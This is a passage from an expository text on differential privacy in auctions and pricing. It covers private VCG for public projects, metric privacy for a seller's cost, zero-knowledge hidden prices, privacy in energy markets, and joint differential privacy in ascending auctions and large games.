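Bidder 1 can still lose money in a particular run. Even without noise, they pay 0.062 and get nothing in return when the mechanism chooses B. With hidden payments at ε = 1, bidder 1 expects to gain 0.438 but has a 36% chance of losing money, and the average loss in those cases is about 1.0, as much as outcome A is worth to them. A cautious bidder might refuse to take part.

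No payment formula can rule out such losses while keeping payments under pure differential privacy. If honest bidders never lose money, an honest bidder who values every outcome at zero must never pay. Under pure differential privacy, a payment with zero probability under one report has zero probability under any other report by the same bidder, since e^ε × 0 is still zero. The bidder would therefore never pay, whatever they reported. Huang and Kannan conclude that a non-trivial private mechanism can be individually rational only in expectation.

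This conclusion depends on the guarantee covering a bidder's own payment. The digital-goods auction protects the price but not the list of buyers, so it can charge only people who bid at least that price, and honest bidders never pay more than the item is worth to them. Joint differential privacy also doesn't cover a bidder's own result, so the argument for this conclusion doesn't apply to it.

### Choosing public projects

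Choosing the outcome at random reduces its total value only slightly when many people share the benefits of a few projects. Suppose a government can build k of m proposed hospitals, and each of n citizens reports a value between 0 and 1 for every possible set. Citizens have reason to want privacy, because those who value a nearby hospital highly are more likely to be ill.

There are at most about m^k possible sets, and the loss depends on the logarithm of that number. Huang and Kannan state that, with probability at least 1 − e^−t, welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

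k ln(m)/ε + t/ε.

The benefits usually grow with the number of citizens, but the loss doesn't. However, the formula omits a factor of 2. Pai and Roth's general bound for a mechanism with exponent ε/2 is twice as large.

With 20 sites, three hospitals and ε = 0.1, k ln(m)/ε is about 90, or 180 with the missing factor. Counting the 1,140 possible sets of three exactly gives a tighter bound on the shortfall, which is at most 20 × ln(1,140/0.05), or about 201, with 95% probability. If 100,000 citizens could get a total value of 50,000 from the best set, a shortfall of 201 is 0.4% of that total.

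A computer can easily score 1,140 sets, but the number of sets grows quickly with k, and even ordinary VCG becomes impractical for large problems of this kind. When n bidders compete for n different items, ordinary VCG is easy to compute, but drawing an assignment with exactly the right probabilities seems hard, because Z is then the permanent of a matrix, which is very difficult to calculate exactly. Huang and Kannan therefore use an efficient approximation. Its small errors affect both the probabilities and the payments, so the mechanism is only approximately truthful, as *Differentially Private Diffusion Auction* (2023) notes. For auctions of bundles of goods, *Differentially Private Machine Learning-powered Combinatorial Auction Design* (2024) also uses the exponential mechanism. Truthfulness there becomes exact in the limit as the market grows, but making it exact in a market of fixed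 size requires further assumptions.

Payments are the more awkward part of the hospital plan. No citizen values the hospitals at more than 1, but at ε = 0.1 each citizen's bill needs noise that averages 10 in size, even if the government keeps the bills secret. The government could instead charge nothing and accept approximate truthfulness, meaning that a citizen could gain at most 0.05 by lying. That seems a much smaller problem than such noisy bills.

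## Hiding the seller's own costs and reserve prices

A seller's cost is a single number, so it can't be hidden among many similar numbers as a bid can. One bid among 1,000 barely affects the best price, but the monopoly price, (1 + c)/2, depends directly on the cost c. Ordinary differential privacy would therefore require the seller to price a unit that costs 0.90 almost as if it cost nothing.

*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem for location data. A phone user in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants has to send a message that depends on their location. If the message would be almost the same from London, the reply would be useless.

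### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Their solution is to let the protection depend on how far apart two secrets are. For a seller's cost, a randomized pricing rule M satisfies metric differential privacy if, for every two costs c and c′ and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(c) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε₀|c − c′|) × Pr[M(c′) ∈ S].

Here ε₀ is the privacy loss per unit of distance. Two costs produce nearly the same distribution of prices if they are close together, but may produce very different ones if they are far apart. With ε₀ = 10, an observer who initially thinks two costs are equally likely can end up with the following beliefs.

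| Distance between the two costs | Largest factor | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 99.3% |

So the seller gives up on hiding whether the cost is high or low, and hides only its exact value.

Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues show in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* that this works for any kind of secret with a sensible measure of distance. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case where the distance between two databases is the number of people whose records differ. They also describe how much an attacker can learn when they already know a lot. Suppose a supplier knows that the seller's cost is between 0.38 and 0.42. With ε₀ = 10, seeing the price changes the probability the supplier assigns to any part of that range by a factor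 of at most e^0.4, or about 1.49.

A seller who advertises a value of ε₀ must also give its unit, because the number alone doesn't specify a guarantee. Andrés and colleagues point out that a privacy loss of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. Similarly, ε₀ = 10 for each dollar is the same guarantee as ε₀ = 0.1 for each cent.

Some rivals know enough to turn a rough figure into an exact one. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport can locate them by learning which city they are in. A seller is exposed in the same way if a rival knows that the seller buys from one of two suppliers, whose charges imply a cost of either 0.20 or 0.60. Because these costs are 0.4 apart, seeing the price can raise the rival's confidence in one of them from 50% to 98.2%.

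### A noisy monopoly price

In the earlier example, buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the unit cost is 0.40, so the best price is 0.70 and the expected profit per buyer is 0.09. The seller wants any two costs 0.1 apart to stay within a factor of e, so ε₀ = 10.

A change of d in the cost moves the best price by d/2. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues' extension of the usual sensitivity rule to distances then gives a Laplace scale of 0.5/10 = 0.05. For example, costs of 0.40 and 0.50 have best prices of 0.70 and 0.75, so the two densities at any price differ by a factor of at most e^(0.05/0.05) = e.

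At price r the expected profit is 0.09 − (r − 0.70)², so the expected loss from noise is the average squared noise. For Laplace noise with scale b this is 2b², here 0.005, or 5.6% of the profit. A buyer who sees a price of 0.70, and who thought all costs equally likely beforehand, will still guess a cost of 0.40, but with only an even chance of being within 0.07 of the true cost and a 95% chance of being within 0.30.

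The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap between costs that the seller wants to hide. If the likelihood of any price may differ by at most a factor of e between two costs 0.2 apart, the seller has to add noise with scale 0.1 and loses about 20% of the profit. Giving the same protection to every pair of costs between 0 and 1 requires a scale of 0.5, as wide as the range of sensible prices. Expected profit then falls to about 0.044, even if the seller raises any price below 0.50 to 0.50 and lowers any price above 1 to 1, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. The seller would earn more, 0.05, by always charging 0.50, which reveals nothing about its cost.

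A fixed price can earn more than the noisy price in the milder case too. A seller who always charges 0.75, the best price for a cost of 0.50, reveals nothing about the cost. With a cost of 0.40, the fixed price earns 0.0875 and the noisy price earns 0.085. The fixed price does better whenever the cost is between about 0.36 and 0.64. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, it loses 25% of the average profit, compared with at most 6% for the noisy price. The seller has to choose between the two policies without looking at the cost, because using the fixed price only when it earns more would reveal that the cost was near 0.50.

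Buyers stay exactly truthful, since the price doesn't depend on what they report. They also gain a little from the noise on average, because a buyer gains more when it lowers the price than they lose when it raises the price. Average buyer surplus rises from 0.045 to 0.0475. This increase equals half of the seller's loss, and the other half goes to no one.

Sellers with thin margins lose a larger share of their profit to the same noise. With a cost of 0.80, the best profit is only 0.01, and the noise removes about 40% of it.

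The seller also has to accept an occasional sale at a loss. With a cost of 0.40, about one in 800 randomly drawn prices falls below cost. If the seller discarded those prices, a price of 0.39 would be possible at a cost of 0.38 but not at 0.40, and the privacy guarantee would fail.

The seller can, however, safely publish the number of units sold. Publishing that number broke the privacy guarantee when the secret was a buyer's value, but here buyers decide based on the price and their own values, so the number sold reveals nothing about the cost beyond what the noisy price already does. Publishing the profit would not be safe, because profit depends directly on the cost.

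### Reserve prices and uneven demand

The same noise can hide what an item is worth to its owner. With evenly spread bids, the best reserve is again (1 + c)/2, where c is the owner's value. In a second-price auction with two bidders and c = 0.40, the best reserve earns the owner 0.162 more on average than keeping the item. Noise with scale 0.05 lowers this gain by about 0.007, or 4%. With five bidders the loss is about 2%, because the second-highest bid sets the price more often. When it does, the bidders learn only that the noisy reserve was no higher than the price.

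Adding noise to the price works here because profit changes smoothly with the price. As with the digital-goods auction, it fails when demand drops sharply at certain prices. Suppose ten customers have known limits, six at 0.70 and four at 0.90, and the cost is 0.40. A price of 0.70 earns 3.0 and a price of 0.90 earns 2.0. Adding noise to 0.70 would raise the price half the time and lose the six customers with the lower limit. It would also fail to give the promised privacy, because the best price jumps from 0.70 to 0.90 when the cost passes 0.567, so two nearly equal costs can have very different best prices.

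The seller can instead use the exponential mechanism to choose between 0.70 and 0.90, with profit as the score. The profit gap between the two prices is 3.4 − 6c, so a change of d in the cost changes the gap by 6d. Setting the odds of choosing 0.70 over 0.90 to e^((10/6) × gap) gives ε₀ = 10. With a cost of 0.40, the seller picks 0.70 with probability 84%, and the average loss is 0.16, or 5%.

A third option is to use a linear program to choose the probability of each output for each possible secret. The program minimizes the expected loss while keeping the probabilities of each output under any two secrets within the required factor of each other. *Beyond Monolithic Perturbation* (Liu, Oluwole and Qiu, 2026) compares this approach with simple distance-based noise. The simple noise is often good enough when the harm from an error depends mainly on its size. When it doesn't, the linear program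 can achieve a lower expected loss, but it can take a lot of computation. A seller with 101 possible costs and 101 possible prices would need 10,201 probabilities and about a million constraints.

Liu and colleagues also stress that the guarantee depends on the chosen distance, and that the designer must choose a suitable one. A difference of 2 cents is negligible for a carmaker, but it is exactly what a chemical maker needs to hide if its cost might be either 2 or 4 cents a litre. The chemical maker would do better to measure distance by the ratio between costs.

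### Drawing the noise once

A seller who draws fresh noise every day gradually reveals the cost. One noisy price has a standard deviation of 0.071 around the true best price, but the average of 20 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.016. A buyer who records the price for 20 days can therefore estimate the cost with a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.14. Andrés and colleagues describe the same effect for a phone that reports one location n times with independent noise, where the guarantee weakens from ε₀ to nε₀. After 20 days, the seller's guarantee allows two costs 0.1 apart to give the observed prices probabilities that differ by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection.

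The seller therefore has to draw the noise once and keep it. The simplest way is to add noise with scale 0.1 to the cost, store the result, and use it in place of the true cost from then on. If the stored figure is 0.46, the price is (1 + 0.46)/2 = 0.73. If demand later grows so that values run up to 1.2, the price becomes (1.2 + 0.46)/2 = 0.83. The seller can calculate a thousand prices and reserves without raising the total above ε₀, because none of them uses the true cost again.

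Reusing the same noise stops working when the true cost changes. If the cost rises from 0.40 to 0.44 and the seller keeps the old noise, the price rises by exactly 0.02 and everyone learns the size of the increase. Drawing fresh noise adds to the total privacy loss. To redraw every quarter and still have ε₀ = 10 for the whole year, even if the cost stays the same all year, the seller needs price noise with scale 0.2 each time. This noise reduces profit by about 31%, even with prices kept between 0.50 and 1.

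The seller often loses less by keeping the old price than by drawing a new one. After a rise in cost from 0.40 to 0.44, the best price is 0.72, and staying at 0.70 loses only 0.0004. But the seller must review the price on fixed dates, because redrawing it only after a large change in cost would reveal that such a change had occurred.

### A hidden price that the seller can't change

Buyers don't have to trust the seller about a posted price, because they see it before they decide. But people who don't buy see it too. A seller who wants to reveal less can keep the price secret, ask the buyer for a bid, and sell at the secret price if the bid is high enough. However, a seller who claims to have drawn the price at random could cheat by seeing a bid of 0.80 and redrawing until the price comes out at 0.79.

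Goethe relied on a lawyer to keep his reserve price fixed and secret, but the lawyer leaked it. Canetti and colleagues use cryptography instead of a lawyer, in work that first appeared in 2023 as *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* and was last revised in June 2026.

Their simplest example is a single hidden price. Suppose it is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 7, and the seller chooses 6, which is 110 in binary. The protocol works as follows:

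1. A public random draw produces two numbers, g and h. All later arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. Finding the power of g that equals h is then believed to be beyond any existing computer.
2. For each binary digit of the price, the seller picks a secret random exponent ρ and publishes g^ρ if the digit is 0 or h^ρ if it is 1. Either way the published number looks completely random, so it says nothing about the digit.
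3. The buyer reports a value.
4. If the value is at least 6, the seller reveals the exponents. The buyer checks them against the published numbers and pays 6.
5. If the value is lower, the seller proves that the price is higher without showing what it is.

The seller can't change a digit later, because that would require writing the same published number as both a power of g and a power of h. Doing so would reveal which power of g equals h, which nobody can compute.

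The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. If the buyer reports 4, the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. So the seller proves that they know the exponent that makes the first published number a power of h, and that they know such an exponent for the second or the third number, without revealing which. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

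The same method gives a second-price auction with a secret reserve that the seller can't adjust after seeing the bids. If the reserve is above the highest bid, the seller proves this and keeps the item. If it is between the two highest bids, the seller reveals it and the winner pays it. If it is below the second-highest bid, the seller proves this and never reveals the reserve.

With several goods, some prices can stay secret even after a sale. Suppose a buyer who wants only one of two items values them at 10 and 7, and buys the first for 6. The buyer gains 4, so all they learn about the second item is that its price is at least 3.

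A hidden rule could also reward lying, so buyers need proof that it doesn't. Canetti and colleagues give an example in which a seller charges s₁ for a 50% chance of the item and s₂ for the other 50%. A buyer gets the first chance if half their reported value is at least s₁, and the second as well if it is also at least s₂. If s₁ is 0.5 and s₂ is 0.2, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 gets nothing by reporting honestly, but gets the item for 0.7 by reporting 1.0. The rule is truthful only if s₁ is no larger than s₂, and the seller can prove this before the sale while keeping both numbers secret. Canetti and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any truthful and individually rational mechanism, under standard assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. Their simple examples need little enough computation to run on a smartwatch.

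### Payments decided by a shared coin

In the examples so far, a buyer who gets the item learns its price. Canetti and colleagues avoid this by making the payment a lottery. Instead of paying $17, the buyer pays $1,000 with probability 17/1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The buyer sees only whether the bill was $0 or $1,000. A buyer who cares only about the average payment has the same reason to be honest as before.

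Neither the buyer nor the seller can trust the other to toss the coin, so they generate a random number together. The seller picks a random number, commits to each of its binary digits and to the opposite of each digit, and proves that each pair contains one 0 and one 1. The buyer then sends another random number. Wherever the buyer's number has a 1, the seller's digit and its opposite swap places. The result is random as long as either of them chose at random, and only the seller knows it. The buyer pays the large sum if this combined number is below the hidden price, and the seller proves that they reported the comparison correctly.

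In the monopoly example with a price of 0.70, a buyer who gets the item would pay 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise. If the seller's cost were 0.50, the price would be 0.75 and the buyer would pay 1 with probability 75%. A bill of 1 is therefore 1.07 times as likely at the higher cost, and a bill of 0 is 1.2 times as likely at the lower one. For these two costs, one bill reveals less than one price with Laplace noise does.

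But the lottery alone isn't differentially private, because it hides only the payment. A buyer with a value of 0.72 gets the item at a price of 0.70 but not at 0.75, so whether the sale goes through reveals with certainty which of the two costs the seller has. Buyers can also pool their bills, and about 840 of them could estimate the price as accurately as they could from 20 freshly drawn noisy prices. The lottery also exposes buyers to losses, since someone who values the item at 0.80 may have to pay 1.

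### Using noise and proofs together

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except what the outcome implies, and adding noise can limit that too. Canetti and colleagues treat limiting what the outcome implies as a complement to their own work, and their remark about weighted Groves mechanisms shows why a seller might need it. In these versions of the VCG mechanism, the seller counts some bidders' values more heavily than others', and anyone who has a single outcome and the reports that led to it can recover the weights.

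For example, suppose a government counts a small firm's bids double. The large firm bids 10 and the small firm bids 4, which counts as 8. The large firm wins and pays 8, the lowest bid with which it would still have won. Anyone who knows the bids can divide 8 by 4 and find the weight. Proving the result correct without disclosing the weight wouldn't prevent this. Before the auction, the government could multiply the weight by a random factor and then keep the new weight fixed. The auction would still be truthful, because the weight wouldn't depend on the bids, and the payment would reveal only the randomized weight.

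The proofs rely on certain calculations being infeasible, and a large quantum computer would break the simple versions above. Laplace noise protects even against an observer with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't stop a seller from changing a secret price.

Noise and commitment are easy to combine for a single hidden price. The seller draws the noise once, commits to the noisy price, takes the bid, and then either reveals the noisy price or proves that it is higher than the bid. The buyer doesn't need proof that the seller drew the noise properly, because the noise protects only the seller and the buyer only needs the price to have been fixed before the bid. Suppose the cost is 0.40, the noisy price is 0.73, and buyers initially think all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

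| Price | Buyer with a value of 0.80 learns | Buyer with a value of 0.60 learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, posted | the cost is 0.40 | the cost is 0.40 |
| Exact, hidden, with a proof | the cost is 0.40 | the cost is above 0.20 |
| Noisy, posted | the cost is probably between 0.16 and 0.76 | the cost is probably between 0.16 and 0.76 |
| Noisy, hidden, with a proof | the cost is probably between 0.16 and 0.76 | the cost is probably above 0.20 |

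"Probably" here means with about 95% probability. Hiding the price helps most against people who don't buy, and the noise helps against buyers. The seller can also add the payment lottery, with the noisy price as the average payment. Even if all the buyers then pool their bills, they can recover only the noisy price, so the original ε₀ still holds.

In the general protocol of Canetti and colleagues for more complicated mechanisms, the random bits that drive the mechanism are public. If the seller computed the noise from those bits by a known formula, a buyer could compute it too and subtract it. To prevent this, the seller can include a secret random relabelling of the bits in the committed rule, so that buyers can't work out the noise from the public bits. The protocol also uses new bits each time it runs, so a seller who deals with the same buyers repeatedly should still put one fixed draw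 into the committed rule.

### A small literature, mostly about energy

No published work appears to apply differential privacy directly to a seller's own cost or reserve price. The calculations above combine general tools with a textbook pricing model, and nobody seems to have tested them in a real market.

Two papers study a related secret, the price a firm is about to charge. In *Private Sequential Learning* (2018), a firm tests a series of prices before a launch, and each test shows whether a higher price would bring in more revenue. By halving the range each time, the firm can find the best price to within 0.1% of the range in ten tests, but a competitor who sees the test prices can see them converge on it. *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (2019) uses the same example to study how few tests a firm needs to find its best price while keeping it unpredictable. One defence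 is to run similar-looking searches in several parts of the range at once, which multiplies the number of tests. Both papers aim to keep the competitor from guessing the price accurately, while the firm itself learns the price exactly, without noise.

Most of the closely related work on market operators concerns electricity and gas. *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation* (2019) uses a distance-based guarantee like the one above to disguise the technical parameters of power lines. It makes lines with similar values hard to tell apart, but very different lines remain distinguishable. *PPSM* (2019) comes closest to hiding a cost. It considers an electricity market and a gas market that clear one after the other and have to exchange data. The aim is to hide sensitive gas market data, such as producers' costs or consumers' demand, from the electricity side. Participation in the gas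 market is public, so the guarantee covers only the participants' data.

Adding noise alone works poorly in these settings because the noisy data may describe a market that could not work. A later paper on the same mechanism, *Differential Privacy for Stackelberg Games* (2020), hides the gas demand profile while ensuring that the noisy version keeps the essential properties of the original problem. In tests based on a real case, the participants' costs improved by up to two orders of magnitude compared with plain Laplace noise. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Synthetic Power System Datasets* (2023) applies a similar idea to data that a grid operator publishes for researchers. It releases artificial line capacities that remain feasible and lead to realistic costs.

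The incentive problem returns when participants add the noise themselves. In *Privacy Impact on Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market* (2021), households that trade electricity with one another choose what figure to report for their demand and generation and how much random noise to add to it. They have an incentive to report a false figure. The monopolist above avoids this problem because the noise goes into a price that no buyer can influence.

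The most thorough test on market data concerns protecting sellers from one another. Electricity generators submit offers that closely follow their fuel costs, and some market operators later publish those offers. *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) describes how this can raise prices. In Alberta, the operator published offers without names shortly after each hour, and firms reacted to the moves of particular rivals. According to analysts at the provincial market watchdog, the published offers made buyers pay about 4% more on average, or roughly $1.1 billion between 2010 and 2015.

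PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, replaces the names of generating units with codes. Ravi tested an attack on this kind of masking using data from Texas, where the names are public and the guesses can be checked. The attack used only public records of plants' capacity, output and outages. Of the masked units that could be checked in 2025, it matched 25% to the right plant and had the right plant among its top five guesses for 45%. Publishing exact totals for groups of units can also reveal a unit's offer, because someone who knows the other offers in the group can subtract them.

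Ravi instead proposes publishing monthly totals by fuel type and price range, with Gaussian noise added. The guarantee covers everything a unit offers in a year, which avoids the repetition error. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the published supply curve stays within 11% of the true curve, and the implied market price stays within $3 per megawatt-hour of the true price. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. For a plant with two units, Ravi's conversion formulas give an ε of about 23. The simulated attack is better evidence of protection. An attacker who knows every other unit's offers could use the exact totals to calculate precisely what share of the remaining unit's capacity was offered at high prices. With the noisy totals, the correlation between the attacker's estimates and the true shares falls to 0.23.

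## Allocating scarce goods when each bidder sees only their own result

A price can be both private and profitable because it depends on many people's reports. Allocating goods privately is harder, because an effective allocation gives people what they asked for and so reveals their requests. Hsu, Huang and colleagues show in *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) that ordinary differential privacy fails here even when nothing is scarce.

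Suppose a seller has unlimited copies of goods A and B, and each buyer values one of them at 1 and the other at 0. The seller could easily give everyone their favourite. But if the list of who got what has to satisfy ε-differential privacy, a buyer who switches favourites can change their own chance of getting either good by a factor of at most e^ε. Let a be the chance that a buyer who prefers A gets A, and b the chance that a buyer who prefers B gets B. Then

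a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε(1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities shows that the average of a and b is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 52.5%, barely above the 50% from tossing a coin for each buyer.

### Lower bounds for oil fields and roads

When each good has only one copy, the ε needed for a near-optimal allocation grows with the size of the market. Huang and Kannan consider n oil companies bidding for n oil fields, where each company gets at most one field and values each field between 0 and 1. They prove that any private mechanism whose expected welfare is within n/10 of the best possible must have an ε at least of order log n.

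Their proof uses a random market in which each company wants only one randomly chosen field and values it at 1. On average, about 63% of the fields are wanted by at least one company, so the best welfare is about 0.63n. A mechanism whose welfare is within n/10 of this must give more than half of the companies the field they want. That leaves fewer than n/2 fields for companies that don't want them. Each company has n − 1 unwanted fields, so its average chance of getting any particular one of them is at most 1/(2(n − 1)). So for at least one company and field, wanting the field multiplies the chance of getting it by at least n − 1, and e^ε must be at least that large.

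With 1,000 companies, ε must be at least 6.9. At that level, an observer could go from 50% to 99.9% sure of something about a company's bid. The exponential mechanism does about as well as the bound allows. It chooses among n! assignments, so its general loss limit is (2/ε) ln(n!), which is a fixed share of n once ε is a large enough multiple of log n.

Huang and Kannan prove a similar bound for a government that buys roads. There are k cities, and each of the k(k − 1)/2 possible roads has a different owner with a private building cost. The government needs a spanning tree, meaning k − 1 roads that connect all the cities. If the expected total cost is within k/24 of the minimum, ε must be at least of order log k. In their test case, each road costs nothing with probability 1/(2k) and costs 1 otherwise. About k/4 of the roads are then free, and they rarely form loops, so the cheapest tree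 uses nearly all of them. A mechanism within k/24 of the minimum must buy about five-sixths of the free roads, but it buys fewer than k of the nearly k²/2 others. A free road is therefore roughly k/2 times as likely to be chosen as one that costs 1. With 1,000 cities, ε must be at least about 6.

Neither bound assumes that the mechanism is truthful, so giving up on honest bidding would not make private allocation any cheaper.

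### Joint differential privacy

These bounds assume an observer who sees the whole allocation, but in many sales bidders see only their own result. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, define a guarantee for this case. Suppose a mechanism M gives each participant a separate result, and let M(x)₋ᵢ be the list of everyone's results except participant i's. M is (ε,δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every participant i, every two inputs x and x′ that differ only in i's report, and every set S of results for the others,

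Pr[M(x)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

Participant i's own result can depend on i's report in any way. The guarantee holds even if all the other participants pool their reports and results, as long as i's result stays secret. In the example with unlimited copies, the seller can now give everyone their favourite. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 because nobody else's result depends on i's report.

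A common way to build such a mechanism is to publish a single message, as if on a billboard, and let each participant work out their own result using only the message and their own data. The billboard lemma of Hsu and colleagues states that if the message is (ε,δ)-differentially private, these results are (ε,δ)-jointly differentially private.

The proof resembles the one for post-processing. Let S be any set of results for the others, and let R be the set of messages that would give them results in S. Changing participant i's data doesn't change R, because the others' data stay the same. The others' results fall in S exactly when the message falls in R, so the message's guarantee also applies to those results.

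In the digital-goods auction, for example, the message is the price, so the auction is jointly private at the same ε. A seller who uses a billboard needs a confidential channel to receive the bids, but not to send the results.

### A private ascending auction

With scarce goods, the message can be a history of prices. Hsu and colleagues adapt a 1982 auction by Kelso and Crawford, in which the prices of several goods rise together and a bidder who loses one good can bid on another. The auction ends when every bidder has the good they value most after subtracting its price, and every good with a positive price has sold out.

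Such an allocation has the highest possible total value, which is the money raised plus the sum of the bidders' gaps between value and price. At the same prices, no other allocation would give any bidder a larger gap. No other allocation would raise more money either, because the auction already sells every copy that has a positive price.

In the private version there are k kinds of good with s copies each, and each of the n bidders wants one item. A computer collects everyone's values, all between 0 and 1, and simulates the bidding:

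1. All prices start at zero. The seller holds back m copies of each good, which leaves s − m for the auction.
2. The computer goes through the bidders in a fixed public order. A bidder without a good bids on the one with the largest gap between value and price, or drops out if no gap is positive.
3. A noisy counter for each good publishes a running total of its bids. Each time the total grows by another s − m, the price rises by α.
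4. A bidder keeps a good until its counter has risen by s − m since their bid. They have then lost it and can bid again.
5. The auction stops when another noisy counter shows that only a small share ρ of the bidders are still without a good they want, or after 8/(αρ) rounds.

The real bidders see only the published totals. Each bidder replays their own bids against these totals to find out which good they won. Because the totals are differentially private, the results are jointly differentially private by the billboard lemma.

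The counters need little noise for the number of totals they publish. Each counter adds noise to the count for each block of turns, then sums blocks to get its totals. For example, the total after 13 turns combines blocks of eight, four and one. Each bid affects only a few blocks, and each total uses only a few, so the error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of turns. Stopping early also keeps any bidder from bidding more than 8/(αρ) times, which limits how much one person can change the counts, however many goods and bidders there are.

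A small example has two copies each of goods A and B, a price step of 0.2, and exact counters, with no copies held back.

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | B |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A |

Bidders 1 and 2 bid on A, and its price rises to 0.2. Bidders 3 and 4 still prefer A at that price, so they take over both copies and the price rises to 0.4. In the second round, bidder 1 has a gap of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so it bids on B. Bidder 2 does the same, which raises the price of B to 0.2. Every bidder now has a good, and the total value is 2.6, the highest possible. If the first two bidders had kept A, the total would have been 2.0.

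With exact counts, the other three bidders could work out that bidder 1 values A at least as much as B, but by no more than 0.4. Adding noise to the counts would hide this, but the market is too small for that. If a counter can be wrong by E bids, the seller must hold back 2E + 1 copies to avoid promising more copies than exist. Even an error of one bid would mean holding back three copies when only two exist. With 2,000 copies of each good and an error of 50 bids, the seller would hold back 101, and at most 201 copies of any good with a positive price would go unused.

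### How many copies it takes

Hsu and colleagues prove that total value is at least OPT − αn with probability 1 − γ, where OPT is the highest possible total value, provided that s is at least of order

1/(α³ε),

multiplied by powers of the logarithms of n, k, 1/α and 1/γ. The loss has three sources: the size of the price steps, the bidders still without a good when the auction stops, and the copies held back. Halving α takes at least eight times as many copies.

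The number of copies the theorem requires grows very slowly with the number of bidders, but the constants in the proof are enormous. With ten goods, a million bidders, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the explicit formula requires about 100 billion copies of each good, while a million would be enough to give everyone their favourite without an auction. With the other settings unchanged, the theorem requires fewer copies of each good than there are bidders only when there are more than 300 billion bidders. The proof may greatly overstate the error in practice, but a seller can't rely on its guarantee in a real market.

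The method also works for bidders who want several items, if raising the price of one good never makes them drop another whose price hasn't changed, a condition economists call gross substitutes. This excludes a bidder who wants two neighbouring spectrum licences or none, and for bidders like that the prices the auction is meant to find may not exist. The guarantee is weaker for bundles, because the loss becomes α times the total number of items in the market, or αnb if nobody wants more than b items.

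### Joint privacy and honest reports

Hsu and colleagues use the prices to coordinate the allocation but never charge them, so a bidder can gain by lying. In the small example, suppose bidder 1 reports values of 1.0 for A and 0 for B. Bidder 1 then keeps bidding on A and ends up sharing it with bidder 3, while bidder 4 moves to B. Bidder 1 gets a good worth 0.9 instead of 0.6, and total value falls from 2.6 to 2.4.

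Charging the final prices would remove this temptation to lie. The lie pushes the price of A to 0.6, which would leave bidder 1 with a gain of 0.3. Honest bidding would leave them with a gain of 0.4, from B at a price of 0.2. In general, one bidder's lie barely changes the probability of any price history, and an honest bidder already gets nearly the best good at the final prices, unless they are one of the few still without a good when the auction stops.

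Unlike ordinary privacy, joint privacy alone doesn't make honesty nearly optimal, because a bidder's report can completely change their own result. Kearns and colleagues restore the incentive to be honest by privately computing an equilibrium, a set of actions in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

### Beach or mountains

This also works without payments. Kearns and colleagues study a service that collects reports and suggests an action to each person, but can't charge anyone or force them to follow the suggestion. Pai and Roth give the example of a navigation service that most of a city's drivers use, which needs them to report their destinations and then take the suggested routes.

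People can have reason to lie even in a large game, where each person's action has little effect on anybody else's payoff. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which many people choose between the beach and the mountains. Let p be the share who go to the beach. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Goes to the beach | Goes to the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Beach lover | 10p | 5(1 − p) |
| Mountain lover | 5p | 10(1 − p) |

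Both types do best by going where everyone else goes, so there are two equilibria. Suppose the service sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach, and each mountain lover gets 5. If one of them claims to love the beach, the service sends everyone to the mountains, and that person gets 10. One person's report can therefore change where everyone goes, even though one person's choice of destination changes anyone else's payoff by only about 0.01.

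Noise removes most of this incentive to lie. If the service adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the number of beach lovers before comparing it with half the group, the noisy count is differentially private with ε = 0.1. An honest report leads to the beach with probability 52.4%, and lying lowers this to 47.6%, so the liar gains about 0.24 on average instead of 5. Everyone still has reason to follow the suggestion, because both destinations are equilibria.

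Kearns and colleagues prove a more general result for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. If a service's suggestions are (ε,δ)-jointly private and nobody can gain more than α by ignoring theirs, then nobody can gain more than α + ε + δ by opting out of the service and choosing for themselves. This is because opting out changes the others' suggestions very little, and the person's own suggestion was already within α of the best action against those suggestions.

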